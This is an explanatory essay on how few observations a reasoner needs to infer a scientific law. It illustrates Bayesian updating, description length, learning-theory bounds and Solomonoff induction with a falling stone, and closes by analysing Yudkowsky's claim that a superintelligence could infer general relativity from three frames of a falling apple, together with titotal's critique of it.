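# How much science automated reasoners can infer from very little data

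## What it means to infer a law from few observations

A scientific law is a compact rule, usually an equation, that predicts observations, including ones nobody has made yet. Finding one has often taken people a long time. Johannes Kepler worked for four years before establishing, in 1609, that Mars moves in an ellipse, and Isaac Newton did not turn Kepler's empirical findings into a mathematical model until 1687. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) opens with this history and traces the hope of automating such work back to at least the 1970s. It is still an open question how few observations a machine would need if it reasoned far better than Kepler or Newton, and the proposed answers differ widely.

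The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of video of a falling apple. Many working scientists, by contrast, have more ideas than they can test. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), the journalist Peter Hall described a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said that over two years their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may over-represent heavy users of AI, who would probably run short of experimental capacity first.

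These views conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's claim is about which hypotheses a reasoner would think of, while the scientists in the survey have plenty of hypotheses but can't quickly find out which are true. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and is no pessimist about what AI can do, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking of each task how much more intelligence helps and what becomes the limiting factor once intelligence is very high. Applying this question to the discovery of laws first requires a way to measure how strongly data support a law.

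### Bayes' rule with three laws and two measurements

An equation's structure is its variables and terms and how they fit together, and its parameters are its numerical constants. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (2026) gives the example of sin(2x) and sin(3.3x + π), which share the structure sin(ax + b) and differ only in the parameters a and b. Ordinary regression takes the structure as given and fits the parameters. Symbolic regression automatically searches for both the structure and the parameters of a formula that fits the data. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes the program as combining operators such as addition, sine and logarithm into candidate equations and returning one or more explicit formulas.

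Suppose someone drops a stone and wants to know how far it falls in t seconds. There are three candidate laws, with the distance s in metres:

- s = 5t, a steady speed
- s = 5t², close to the truth near the Earth's surface
- s = 5t³

Each candidate needs a starting probability, its prior. Let the priors be 50%, 30% and 20%, on the hunch that lower powers are likelier. The observer's readings have a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of half a metre. The likelihood of a law is the probability it gave to the reading that in fact came up, and the posterior is the law's probability once that reading is in. Bayes' rule connects the three:

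posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all the candidates)

The observer's first reading is 1.5 metres at half a second. The steady-speed law predicts 2.5 metres at that time, which is off by two standard deviations. For a bell-shaped error, the likelihood of the reading under that law is proportional to e^(−2²/2), about 0.135. The square law predicts 1.25 metres, which is much closer. The second reading is 7.0 metres at 1.2 seconds, and the posteriors from the first reading become the priors for this one.

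| Law | Prior | Likelihood, first reading | Posterior | Likelihood, second reading | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5t | 50% | 0.135 | 18.0% | 0.135 | 3.6% |
| s = 5t² | 30% | 0.882 | 70.5% | 0.923 | 96.3% |
| s = 5t³ | 20% | 0.216 | 11.5% | 0.005 | 0.1% |

Two rough measurements nearly settle which law is right because the list had only three laws, including the right one, and the prior for the right one was not too low. With priors of 79%, 1% and 20% instead, the same two readings leave the steady-speed law ahead, by 63% to 36%. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that the weight of the data grows in proportion to the number of observations while the prior stays fixed, so with enough data the prior stops mattering, unless it was zero to begin with. With only two readings, the result can still depend on the prior.

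The timing of the readings also mattered. At exactly one second all three laws give 5 metres, so a reading taken then, however precise, would multiply every prior by the same number and leave the laws' relative probabilities unchanged. At two seconds the laws give 10, 20 and 40 metres, so a single reading with the same half-metre error would have been decisive.

One can also do the sum in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Stating something that had probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in the best possible code, so probable things take fewer bits to state than improbable ones. The description length of a law is the number of bits needed to state the law, plus the number needed to state the data with its help. The square law takes 1.74 bits to state, and the two readings take another 0.30. For the steady-speed law, the figures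 are 1.00 and 5.77. (Both figures for the data leave out a constant that is the same for every candidate.) The square law takes slightly more bits to state but far fewer for the data, so its total is about 4.7 bits shorter. That difference corresponds to a factor of roughly 27, the ratio between the two laws' final posteriors in the table. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that, in general, the most probable law is the one with the shortest description. They count in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

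### Why fitting is not discovering

The example is artificial because somebody wrote the list of possible laws. In *Theory of Probability*, the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys (1948) also used a falling body, to show how long a complete list would be. The familiar law s = a + ut + ½gt² agrees with the readings at times t₁ to tₙ. Adding the term f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) gives a new law. At each time of measurement one of the brackets is zero, so the new law agrees with the old one there for any function f that stays finite at those times. At any other time the new law can give any distance.

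For the stone, one such family is s = 5t² + kt(t − 0.5)(t − 1.2). Every value of k gives the same distances as the square law at 0, 0.5 and 1.2 seconds. At two seconds, k = 0 gives 20 metres, k = 5 gives 32 and k = −5 gives 8. All these curves have the same likelihood given only those two readings, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where the priors put them, however intelligent the reasoner is.

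A third reading rules out most of these curves, but infinitely many others remain, because the same construction works with three readings. Choosing among them requires something besides the data. Jeffreys observed that applied mathematicians choose the simplest law, and that nothing in deductive logic justifies this choice. Real readings contain errors and don't lie exactly on the simple curve, yet scientists still prefer it to a polynomial with enough terms to pass through every reading.

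Jeffreys tried to quantify the preference for simpler laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, he proposed writing a law as a differential equation and giving it a prior probability of 2^(−k), where k is the equation's order plus its degree plus the absolute values of its coefficients. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability when applied to whole families of laws. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the law is a parabola" can't be less probable than "the law is a straight line". Counting only curves with a nonzero squared term as parabolas fixes this problem, but Jeffreys could still have chosen a penalty other than 2^(−k).

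Part of the preference for simplicity needs no such choice. In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, the physicist David MacKay (2003) considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule could be "add 4 each time", or it could be a cubic in which the next number is −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, where x is the previous number. The cubic also reproduces all four numbers exactly, but it continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay gives the two types of rule equal priors and calculates how probable each makes the sequence. An "add n" rule has two free whole numbers, the starting value and n. If each can lie anywhere from −50 to 50, one pair out of 101 × 101 yields the data, a probability of about 0.0001. The cubic rule has a starting value and three free fractions, and so few of their possible settings yield the data that the probability is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The four numbers therefore favour "add 4" by forty million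 to one, even though the priors were equal. A flexible type of law spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it assigns little to any one of them.

This also explains why the curves with k in them are suspicious: somebody built them around the times of the two readings. Without that knowledge, the family would have needed two more free numbers in place of 0.5 and 1.2. For any sizeable k, most settings of those numbers would have missed the readings, and the family would have been penalized just as the cubic is. It escapes the penalty only if we suppose that the law of nature depends on when the observer took the readings. That supposition is absurd, but rejecting it requires a prior. MacKay acknowledges that the forty million depends on the ranges assumed for the free numbers, and that no inference works without assumptions.

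Symbolic regression software runs into this problem in practice. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested two programs on data generated from the simplest possible law, a constant (31), plus noise, using 10, 100 and 1,000 points and four levels of noise. At its default settings, the widely used program PySR returned something more complicated than a constant every time, even with 1,000 points. A program that minimises description length found the constant every time. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo helped to develop the second program and the test is very small, so it is weak evidence about which program is better in general. Much of PySR's failure came from its rule for choosing a formula, which looks for the point where a little extra complexity brings the largest drop in error. That rule can never choose the simplest formula.

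The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which checks the law against observations that weren't used to find it. If the observer takes one more reading at two seconds and gets about 20 metres, that rules out the curves with k = 5 and k = −5, but not those with k very close to zero or those with an extra bracket (t − 2). The square law has then passed a test it could have failed, while a curve adjusted afterwards to fit the new reading has not. It also matters where the new observations lie. Scientists at a 2025 meeting summarised by Bartlett and colleagues stressed that a formula can do well between the points it was fitted to and go badly wrong beyond them.

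Choosing the simplest law is also difficult because a formula can be long in one mathematical language and short in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, information theory offers a partial answer, since certain measures of simplicity agree asymptotically whichever language one starts from. This helps less when the data are few, because a difference of a few bits between two languages can then outweigh everything the observations contribute.

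### Four things that can run out

An attempt to infer a law can fail because the data contain too little information. The reading at one second is the extreme case, but noise can have the same effect. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo state that, for a limited number of observations, there is a noise level above which no algorithm can identify the true law from the observations alone.

Inference can also fail for lack of prior knowledge. Bayes' rule ranks candidate laws but, as MacKay remarks, gives no method for inventing them. A law that nobody has proposed gets no probability, however well it would have fitted the data. Prior knowledge also helps by narrowing the candidates. Bartlett and colleagues mention symmetries, conservation laws, known behaviour at extremes and the requirement that all terms have consistent units, each of which rules out many formulas before anyone looks at the data.

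Computation is also a limit, because a search may never reach the true law even when it is among the candidate formulas and the data clearly favour it. For formulas built from one variable, one kind of constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are about 2.8 million ways to write one with five operations and about 36 trillion with ten, counting equivalent formulas separately. Bartlett and colleagues warn that too large a space of formulas can make the search intractable, while too small a space can leave out the right answer.

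The last of the four is experiments. A reasoner who can ask for a reading at two seconds needs far fewer readings than one who has to take whatever comes, but somebody still has to drop the stone to get that reading. The time and money needed for a test vary enormously between fields. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate in mathematics takes almost no time or money, and programs have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades by generating and scoring many candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

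Greater intelligence helps with these four limits to different degrees. It can make the search more efficient, draw more out of existing knowledge and pick better experiments, but it can't add information to a fixed set of readings. Yudkowsky accepts that last limit but thinks human scientists have come nowhere near it. If he is right, people run out of ideas and the capacity to search long before they run out of data. Whether he is right depends on quantities that differ from one problem to the next. The sections below cover the four limits in turn, beginning with the information in a single observation.

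## How much information an observation carries about a law

Two rough readings were nearly enough to identify the law of the falling stone because there were only three candidates. Realistic lists are much longer, but picking one of M equally likely laws takes only log₂ M bits of information. For a million laws, that is about twenty bits, or twenty answers that each halve the number of remaining laws.

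*That Alien Message* states that one more bit can't, on average, remove more than half of the remaining probability, however clever the question. An unlikely answer can remove more. If only 1% of the laws imply "yes", a "yes" removes 99% of them and carries 6.6 bits. But the answer will be "no" 99 times in 100, and a "no" carries almost no information, so the question gives 0.08 bits on average.

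Suppose the law is a formula of 15 symbols from an alphabet of 20 (variables, digits, operators and brackets). Each symbol takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, so the formula takes about 65 bits. This is too high for the structure, because many strings of 15 symbols are not valid formulas and many others are different ways of writing the same formula, but precise numerical constants need extra bits. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) counts b bits for every parameter stored to b bits of precision, and three significant digits take about 10 bits. Two such constants would bring the total to about 85 bits.

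Either way, this is very little information. An eight-letter word stored as plain text takes 64 bits. If an observer could receive the relevant bits directly, a law of nature would fit in a very short message.

### What one noisy measurement can deliver

A digital instrument may show ten digits, but noise makes most of them meaningless. Claude Shannon's theory of communication puts a ceiling on what is left. If the noise is bell-shaped, one measurement yields at most

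½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits.

The signal here is the variance of the measured quantity's possible values, given what the observer already knows, and the noise is the variance of the instrument's errors. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the possible values spread ten times as widely as the errors. The ceiling is 3.3 bits per measurement, about as much as learning which of ten equally likely levels the quantity is at. Dividing the 15-symbol formula's 65 bits by 3.3 gives about 20 measurements.

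| Signal-to-noise ratio | Most bits per measurement | Fewest measurements for 65 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | about 9,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 130 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 7 |

Each row of the table represents an instrument with a tenth of the error of the one above it. This improvement saves thousands of measurements when the noise is much larger than the signal, but only a few when the instrument is already precise.

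*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a lower bound on the chance that an observer who stops early will name the wrong law, whatever method of guessing they use. With M equally likely laws and I bits of information, that probability is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M. After ten measurements of 3.3 bits each, it is at least 47%, and usually much higher. If each measurement rules out the same fraction of the remaining formulas, about three billion are left after ten, and a guess among them is almost certain to be wrong.

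Real experiments will also rarely manage with only twenty measurements, because that minimum holds only if no measurement repeats information from the others. Successive readings of a smooth curve share much of their information. For example, someone who knows where the stone was at 0.5 and 0.7 seconds can guess fairly well where it was at 0.6.

For some problems, treating inference as decoding a message sent over a noisy channel shows both how many measurements are necessary and how many are sufficient. *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Jin, Kim and Rao, 2010) derives both for the problem of identifying which few of many possible terms are present in a signal from noisy measurements. When the number of terms present is fixed, the paper gives the exact rate at which the required number of measurements grows.

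### How many examples are enough

Learning theory instead gives a number of examples that is guaranteed to be enough, though for a more modest goal. Suppose each candidate formula predicts whether a beam of given length and thickness will hold a given load. The learner sees randomly drawn beams, each marked "held" or "broke", and picks any formula that gets all of them right. The goal is a formula that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future beams, and the learner accepts a probability δ of failing to get one.

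The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* proves how many examples this takes in a few steps:

1. Call a formula bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of beams. It gets one random beam right with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It therefore gets m independent beams right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most M bad formulas, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is below M × e^(−εm).
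4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives m = (ln M + ln 1/δ)/ε.

For the 20¹⁵ possible formulas, with an error rate (ε) and a chance of failure (δ) of 1% each, about 5,000 beams are needed. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million adds only about 900 beams. Halving the error rate doubles the total.

Five thousand is much more than twenty partly because a "held" or "broke" result carries at most one bit, and usually far less once most of the surviving formulas agree. The proof also has to hold for any distribution of beams, including one where informative cases almost never turn up. It assumes that some formula on the list is perfect. If none is, the class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give the number as (2/ε²) ln(2M/δ), about a million in this example.

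The guarantee also covers only prediction. The learner's formula is right for 99% of beams like those it has seen, but it may not be the true law of beams and could be wrong for every beam longer than those in the sample.

### What a preference for simple laws changes

If all formulas of up to 15 symbols are equally likely, as assumed so far, singling out any one of them takes 65 bits, whatever its length. Suppose instead that half the prior goes to one-symbol formulas, a quarter to two-symbol formulas and so on, with each share divided equally among the formulas of that length. A five-symbol formula then takes 27 bits and a fifteen-symbol one takes 80. At 3.3 bits per measurement, the short formula needs 8 measurements and the long one 24. This prior reduces the data needed to find short laws but increases the data needed to find long ones. No prior can reduce the data needed for every law,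 because the probabilities must add up to one.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) makes the same change to the number of examples needed. It replaces ln M with ln(1/P), where P is the prior of the formula the learner chooses, so formulas with shorter descriptions need fewer examples. For the beams, the number falls to about 2,300 for a five-symbol formula and rises to about 6,000 for a fifteen-symbol one.

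Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks because the result doesn't depend on believing it. Any assignment of probabilities will do, as long as the learner fixes it before seeing the data. If the true laws turn out to be long formulas, the guarantee still holds, but the learner will need more examples or will find no short formula that fits. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) builds a philosophical defence of simplicity on such results. It argues that a learner must give up some fit in exchange for simplicity to be assured that its error on past data fairly indicates its error on new data. The argument holds even if the truth isn't simple, but it requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. That is a serious restriction in science, where people most want to use a law in conditions that nobody has tried.

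Langford constructed cases in which the bound can't be made much tighter. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, most obviously when many candidates make the same predictions, because it counts each formula separately even when they agree on everything and are effectively one candidate.

### Solomonoff induction

Around 1960 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prediction scheme that takes the preference for simple laws to its extreme. The scheme represents all observations as a string of bits and considers every program for some universal computer (one that can run any program) whose output begins with that string. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so a 30-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 40-bit one. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. *A Philosophical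 Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this as a union of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Occam's advice to prefer the simple ones.

*That Alien Message* names this scheme as the theoretical limit on what a reasoner could extract from data, so it matters what the mathematics guarantees. Let K be the complexity of the true process, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program for it. That program has weight 2^(−K), so the mixture of all programs gives any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives them. However long the data, the mixture's predictions can therefore cost at most K bits more in total than those of someone who knew the true process. In nats, that is K ln 2. A predicted probability that is off by d (0.7 instead of 0.9, say, where d is 0.2) costs at least 2d² nats on average. It follows that the expected sum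 of d² over all predictions, forever, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound, originally Solomonoff's, with an added constant that doesn't depend on the process.

For a process of 65 bits, leaving the constant aside, the bound on the total squared error is 22.5. This is small for an infinite sequence of predictions, but it is less useful at the start. A predictor that gives 50% to a bit which the true law fixes is off by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the total, so the bound allows 90 such predictions. Measuring the loss in bits is stricter and allows 65, since each such prediction loses exactly one bit. The predictor could therefore learn nothing up to that point and still satisfy the guarantee. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's bound the main justification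 for using the method on long sequences of low complexity, but a handful of observations is too short for that justification to apply.

The bound is also small only if the whole stream of data is simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic description of which films exist would be enormous, and the bound includes the complexity of both. They proved that if every second bit copies the one before it and the others can be anything, the error on the copied bits shrinks to zero, but for some sequences the sum of those errors is infinite. For learning a yes-or-no rule that runs within a fixed time limit, they found that the sum of the errors, each raised to any power above one, depends on the length of the rule and not on how complicated the inputs are. This is closer to science, where a law of falling bodies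 has to predict where a stone lands, not which stones people will choose to drop.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it would require finding every program that prints the data, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will run forever. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) retells an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, however fast the computer. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rates less likely. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance.

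The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, just as a formula's length depends on the mathematical language. Neth uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of emeralds that are "grue", meaning green if already observed and blue otherwise. The program for "all green" is shorter than the program for "all grue" on a natural machine, but longer on a perverse enough one. The usual reply is that program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, so the machines' predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, still describe the choice of machine as a big open question.

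Neth's own objection is that the reply fails for any method we could actually run, because two computable approximations can disagree forever. When data are scarce, the constant alone can determine which law is favored. A translating program of 100 bits can shift the odds between two laws by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while twenty good measurements supply at most 67 bits of information.

### Predicting well without knowing the law

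The mixture's predictions can be excellent while its weight is still spread over many laws that agree about the next observation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives an example of accurate prediction without any confidence in a general law. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that every fraction of black ravens from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then sees 100 ravens, all black. The probability that the next one is black is 101/102, or 99%. The probability that all ravens are black is still exactly zero, and would stay zero after a million black ravens, because the fraction 1 was a single point among infinitely many and had zero prior probability.

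If the observer instead gives "all ravens are black" a prior probability of one half, the same 100 ravens raise its probability to 99%. The data and the quality of the next prediction are almost the same in both cases. The law's probability differs because the observer included it among the hypotheses only in the second case.

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) found in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* that when noise is high, the formula with the shortest description predicts new data about as well as anything could, even though it is the wrong formula. The noise hides the difference between the right and wrong formulas in both the old data and the new.

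### How well data separate two laws

One can calculate exactly how much a reading helps to tell two particular laws apart. Suppose law A is true and predicts the value a, while law B predicts b. The reading is y = a + e, where e is bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. Under such noise, the logarithm of a law's likelihood is −(y − prediction)²/2σ² plus a constant that is the same for both laws. The log-odds that A gains over B from this reading are therefore

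[(y − b)² − (y − a)²] / 2σ².

Write d for the difference in predictions, a − b. Then y − b is d + e and y − a is just e, so the expression becomes

(d² + 2de) / 2σ².

The noise is zero on average, so the term with e drops out, and the expected gain is d²/2σ² nats. For independent readings the gains add up:

expected log-odds gained = (sum of squared differences in prediction) / 2σ².

For the stone, the square law and the steady-speed law differ by 1.25 metres at half a second and by 1.2 metres at 1.2 seconds. With an error of half a metre, the expected gain is 6.0 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1. The two actual readings gave 3.8 nats, or 44 to 1. This shortfall of 2.2 nats is within ordinary chance variation, since the standard deviation of the gain is the square root of twice its expected value, here 3.5 nats.

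The information in a reading grows with the square of the difference between the two laws' predictions. If the predictions differ by one standard deviation of noise, each reading yields half a nat, so about nine readings bring even odds to 100 to 1. If they differ by a tenth as much, it takes about 900. Taking a reading where the laws disagree strongly is therefore far more effective than repeating one where they nearly agree. At two seconds the laws are 10 metres apart, and one reading yields 200 nats. At 1.02 seconds they are 10 centimetres apart, and it would take about 240 readings to gain 5 nats.

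A gain of 200 nats is consistent with the ceiling of a few bits per measurement, because the two figures measure different things. Log-odds measure how strongly the data count against one particular rival, and they have no upper limit. Information measures how much uncertainty the reading removed. With two equally likely laws there is only one bit of uncertainty, so no reading can remove more than that. A gain of 200 nats is far more than is needed to choose between them, and it does nothing to separate the square law from a third law that also predicts 20 metres at two seconds.

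Free parameters make laws harder to tell apart. If law B is s = vt with an adjustable speed v, then d is the difference that remains with the best-fitting v. For the two readings above, that v is about 5.5, and the expected gain falls from 6.0 nats to 5.2. But if the observer takes every reading at 1.2 seconds, v = 6 gives the same prediction as the square law, 7.2 metres, and the expected gain is zero.

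This is why the raw size of a data set is a poor guide to what one can learn from it. A million readings at 1.2 seconds pin down how far the stone falls in that time, but they provide zero bits about which of these two laws is right. Copies of a reading add no information, and neither do digits beyond the instrument's precision. *That Alien Message* includes the same caveats: a redundant message can't convey more than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In the essay's fictional story, scientists receive an image of 4,194,304 bits from another universe and, after years of work, are left with two rival theories of what it shows. When a second image starts to arrive ten years later, the first 128 bits are enough to discredit one theory, because the two had agreed on millions of bits but disagreed on these.

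A video frame of a falling object contains millions of bits, nearly all of them about colours, textures and camera noise. How well the frame distinguishes between rival laws of gravity depends on how many pixels apart those laws place the object, compared with the uncertainty in its measured position.

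## Whether three frames of a falling apple could reveal gravity

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims only that by the third frame of the falling apple, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curving of space and time, would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He says Newton's mechanics might rank above it, and that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

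Yudkowsky's main reason is that the laws of physics are short to write down. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, so a good enough mathematician can arrive at the idea before seeing any evidence for it. His other reason is that human science infers less from data than is theoretically possible. He thinks humans would come up with general relativity too, if a whole civilisation spent ten years on each frame. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently.

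Both reasons are about the reasoner. What the frames contribute is a separate matter, and one can calculate it.

### What three frames measure

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second, a metre of the scene fills 1,000 rows of pixels, and the observer can locate the apple to within half a pixel, or 0.5 mm. Suppose also that the observer somehow knows the frame rate and the scale. Two frames then give the apple's speed, and a third gives its acceleration. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the distances the apple has fallen in the three frames, then

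(x₃ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = g × (1/30 second)² = 1.09 cm,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The middle position counts twice, so the three position errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) × 0.5 mm, or about 1.2 mm. The observer therefore learns g to about 11%.

That is plenty to show that the apple is speeding up. At a steady speed the result would be zero, which is nine standard errors away. The expected gain in log-odds over a steady-speed law is about 40 nats, or 57 bits. But three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because they supply only one value for it. A fourth frame supplies a second value, but any change in acceleration below about 2 m/s², a fifth of g, would be smaller than the measurement error.

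Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull weakens with distance from the Earth's centre rather than staying constant. For a small rise of height h, it weakens by a fraction 2h/R, where R is the Earth's radius. For one metre, that is 3 parts in 10 million. Relativity changes the apple's fall by a fraction of roughly v²/c², where v is the apple's speed and c is the speed of light. An apple that has fallen a metre is moving at 4.4 metres per second, so the correction is about 2 parts in 10¹⁶.

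Averaging n independent triples of frames divides the error by √n, so shrinking an 11% error to the size of the effect takes (0.11 ÷ effect)² triples. A camera that films continuously collects ten triples a second.

| What the frames would have to show | Size of the effect relative to g | Triples needed | Filming time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple speeds up | 1 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| Gravity is weaker a metre higher up | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 400 years |
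| Relativity alters the fall | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10²¹ years |

The middle row applies only if the observer already knows the exact pull at the bottom. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about nine times as many triples as the last two rows give.

A cleverer observer could do much better by fitting one curve to all 14 frames of an apple's one-metre fall, which gives g to about 0.17%. About 30 million such falls would then match the precision of the 130 billion triples. If the observer also used the apple's whole outline to locate it ten times more precisely, 300,000 falls would be enough. Air resistance would then be a bigger obstacle than random error. At one metre per second, it is about a thousandth of the apple's weight, or some 3,000 times the effect in question, so the observer would also need a very accurate theory of air resistance. Detecting the relativistic correction would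 still take about 6 × 10²³ falls.

### Other explanations of the same fall

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's passage is wrong or at least misleading. Titotal grants that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edges, and some disappear at one edge while new ones appear at the other. That is enough to suggest a solid three-dimensional object, but titotal argues that inferring gravity is harder.

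Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but two apples filmed side by side fall at the same rate and don't approach each other. To someone who knows nothing of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the attraction is

Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.01) ÷ 0.25 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

and dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². (The critique gives 2 × 10⁻¹² because it leaves out this division. Left alone in a vacuum, the apples would collide after about 30 hours and not, as it has it, five days.) The correction doesn't rescue the webcam. In one second each apple moves 13 trillionths of a metre towards the other, and a gentle breeze pushes on it several billion times harder. More footage might not help either, since two neighbouring apples could disturb the air in a way that nudges them together.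 When Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, he needed balls of about 160 kg, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

If the attraction is invisible, other explanations look better than Newton's. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, things might accelerate downwards by nature, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, which Einstein regarded as indistinguishable from gravity on a small scale. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. One commenter didn't find this so implausible, because nobody would assume that the world stops at the edge of the frame, and anyone who has thought of masses attracting each other will soon think of planets.

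Commenters and titotal had a similar exchange about why the force should fall off as 1/r² rather than as 1/r³ or in some other way. The commenters argued that the inverse square is the natural guess because, in three dimensions, an influence spreading out from a point covers a sphere whose area grows as r². titotal agreed that it would be worth considering, but asked what evidence there was in three frames that the force varies with distance at all. By the calculation above, the frames contain practically no evidence of such variation.

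Historically, the evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, though the critique *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* gives the figure as 38. Light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. A film of an apple would show neither effect. But a commenter on the critique pointed out that in everyday conditions both theories predict a force very close to Gm₁m₂/r², so even an observer who had established that formula would have no evidence for Newton over Einstein either, and would have to rank the theories by simplicity.

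On that question titotal thought Newton the clear winner, with far fewer symbols and no curved spacetime. Someone programming a falling apple wouldn't even bother with Newton's law of attraction and would write F = mg, a constant force. The commenter replied that this confuses how long a law takes to compute with how long it takes to state. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

Rμν − ½R gμν + Λgμν = κTμν

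Each of these symbols needs a definition, but so does the flat space that Newton's theory assumes. titotal eventually conceded that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. An observer with three frames of an apple doesn't know that. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim but still held that Newton's theory shouldn't automatically be the default.

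Several commenters hoped the observer could get that knowledge from the light in the picture. A real frame contains shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend light, and a theory of light could lead to electromagnetism and from there to relativity. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three totals, for red, green and blue, and a spectrum can't be recovered from three numbers. The observer would also have to guess that light has frequencies.

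How a blade of grass of a given length droops depends on its weight divided by its stiffness, so a blade that is twice as heavy and twice as stiff has exactly the same shape. Nobody could therefore work out the strength of gravity from the picture without already knowing how dense and how stiff grass is. The stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that don't show up in a webcam image.

The critique invites readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and to work out how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Near the end, it reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Some commenters thought this unfair, because a photograph may carry traces of real physics that a rendering lacks. Others argued that a program for drawing apples is more complicated than the laws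 of physics, or that a universe must have something like our physics before apples can grow in it. This last argument has some force for a reasoner that could work out which simple laws lead to chemistry and life, but nobody knows how to do that calculation. The example does prove that a convincing picture of an apple can be made without using the law one is supposed to infer from it.

### The cost of getting from a law to pixels

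Another point from the comments, about what a complete hypothesis has to include, seems to me more important than the dispute over symbols.

A law of gravity alone is not enough to predict the pixels in the frames. The hypothesis must also specify that a camera exists, how it turns light into numbers, the size of the planet it stands on, and that the planet has apples. These details may take many more bits to state than the law itself.

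Nobody has counted the bits needed to describe the fundamental laws or the linking rules. Guesses run from about 500 to a few thousand bits for the laws, and up to a megabyte, or eight million bits, for the rules. If the rules are that long, a reasoner that looks for the shortest total description might settle on a law more complicated than Newton's because its linking rules are simpler.

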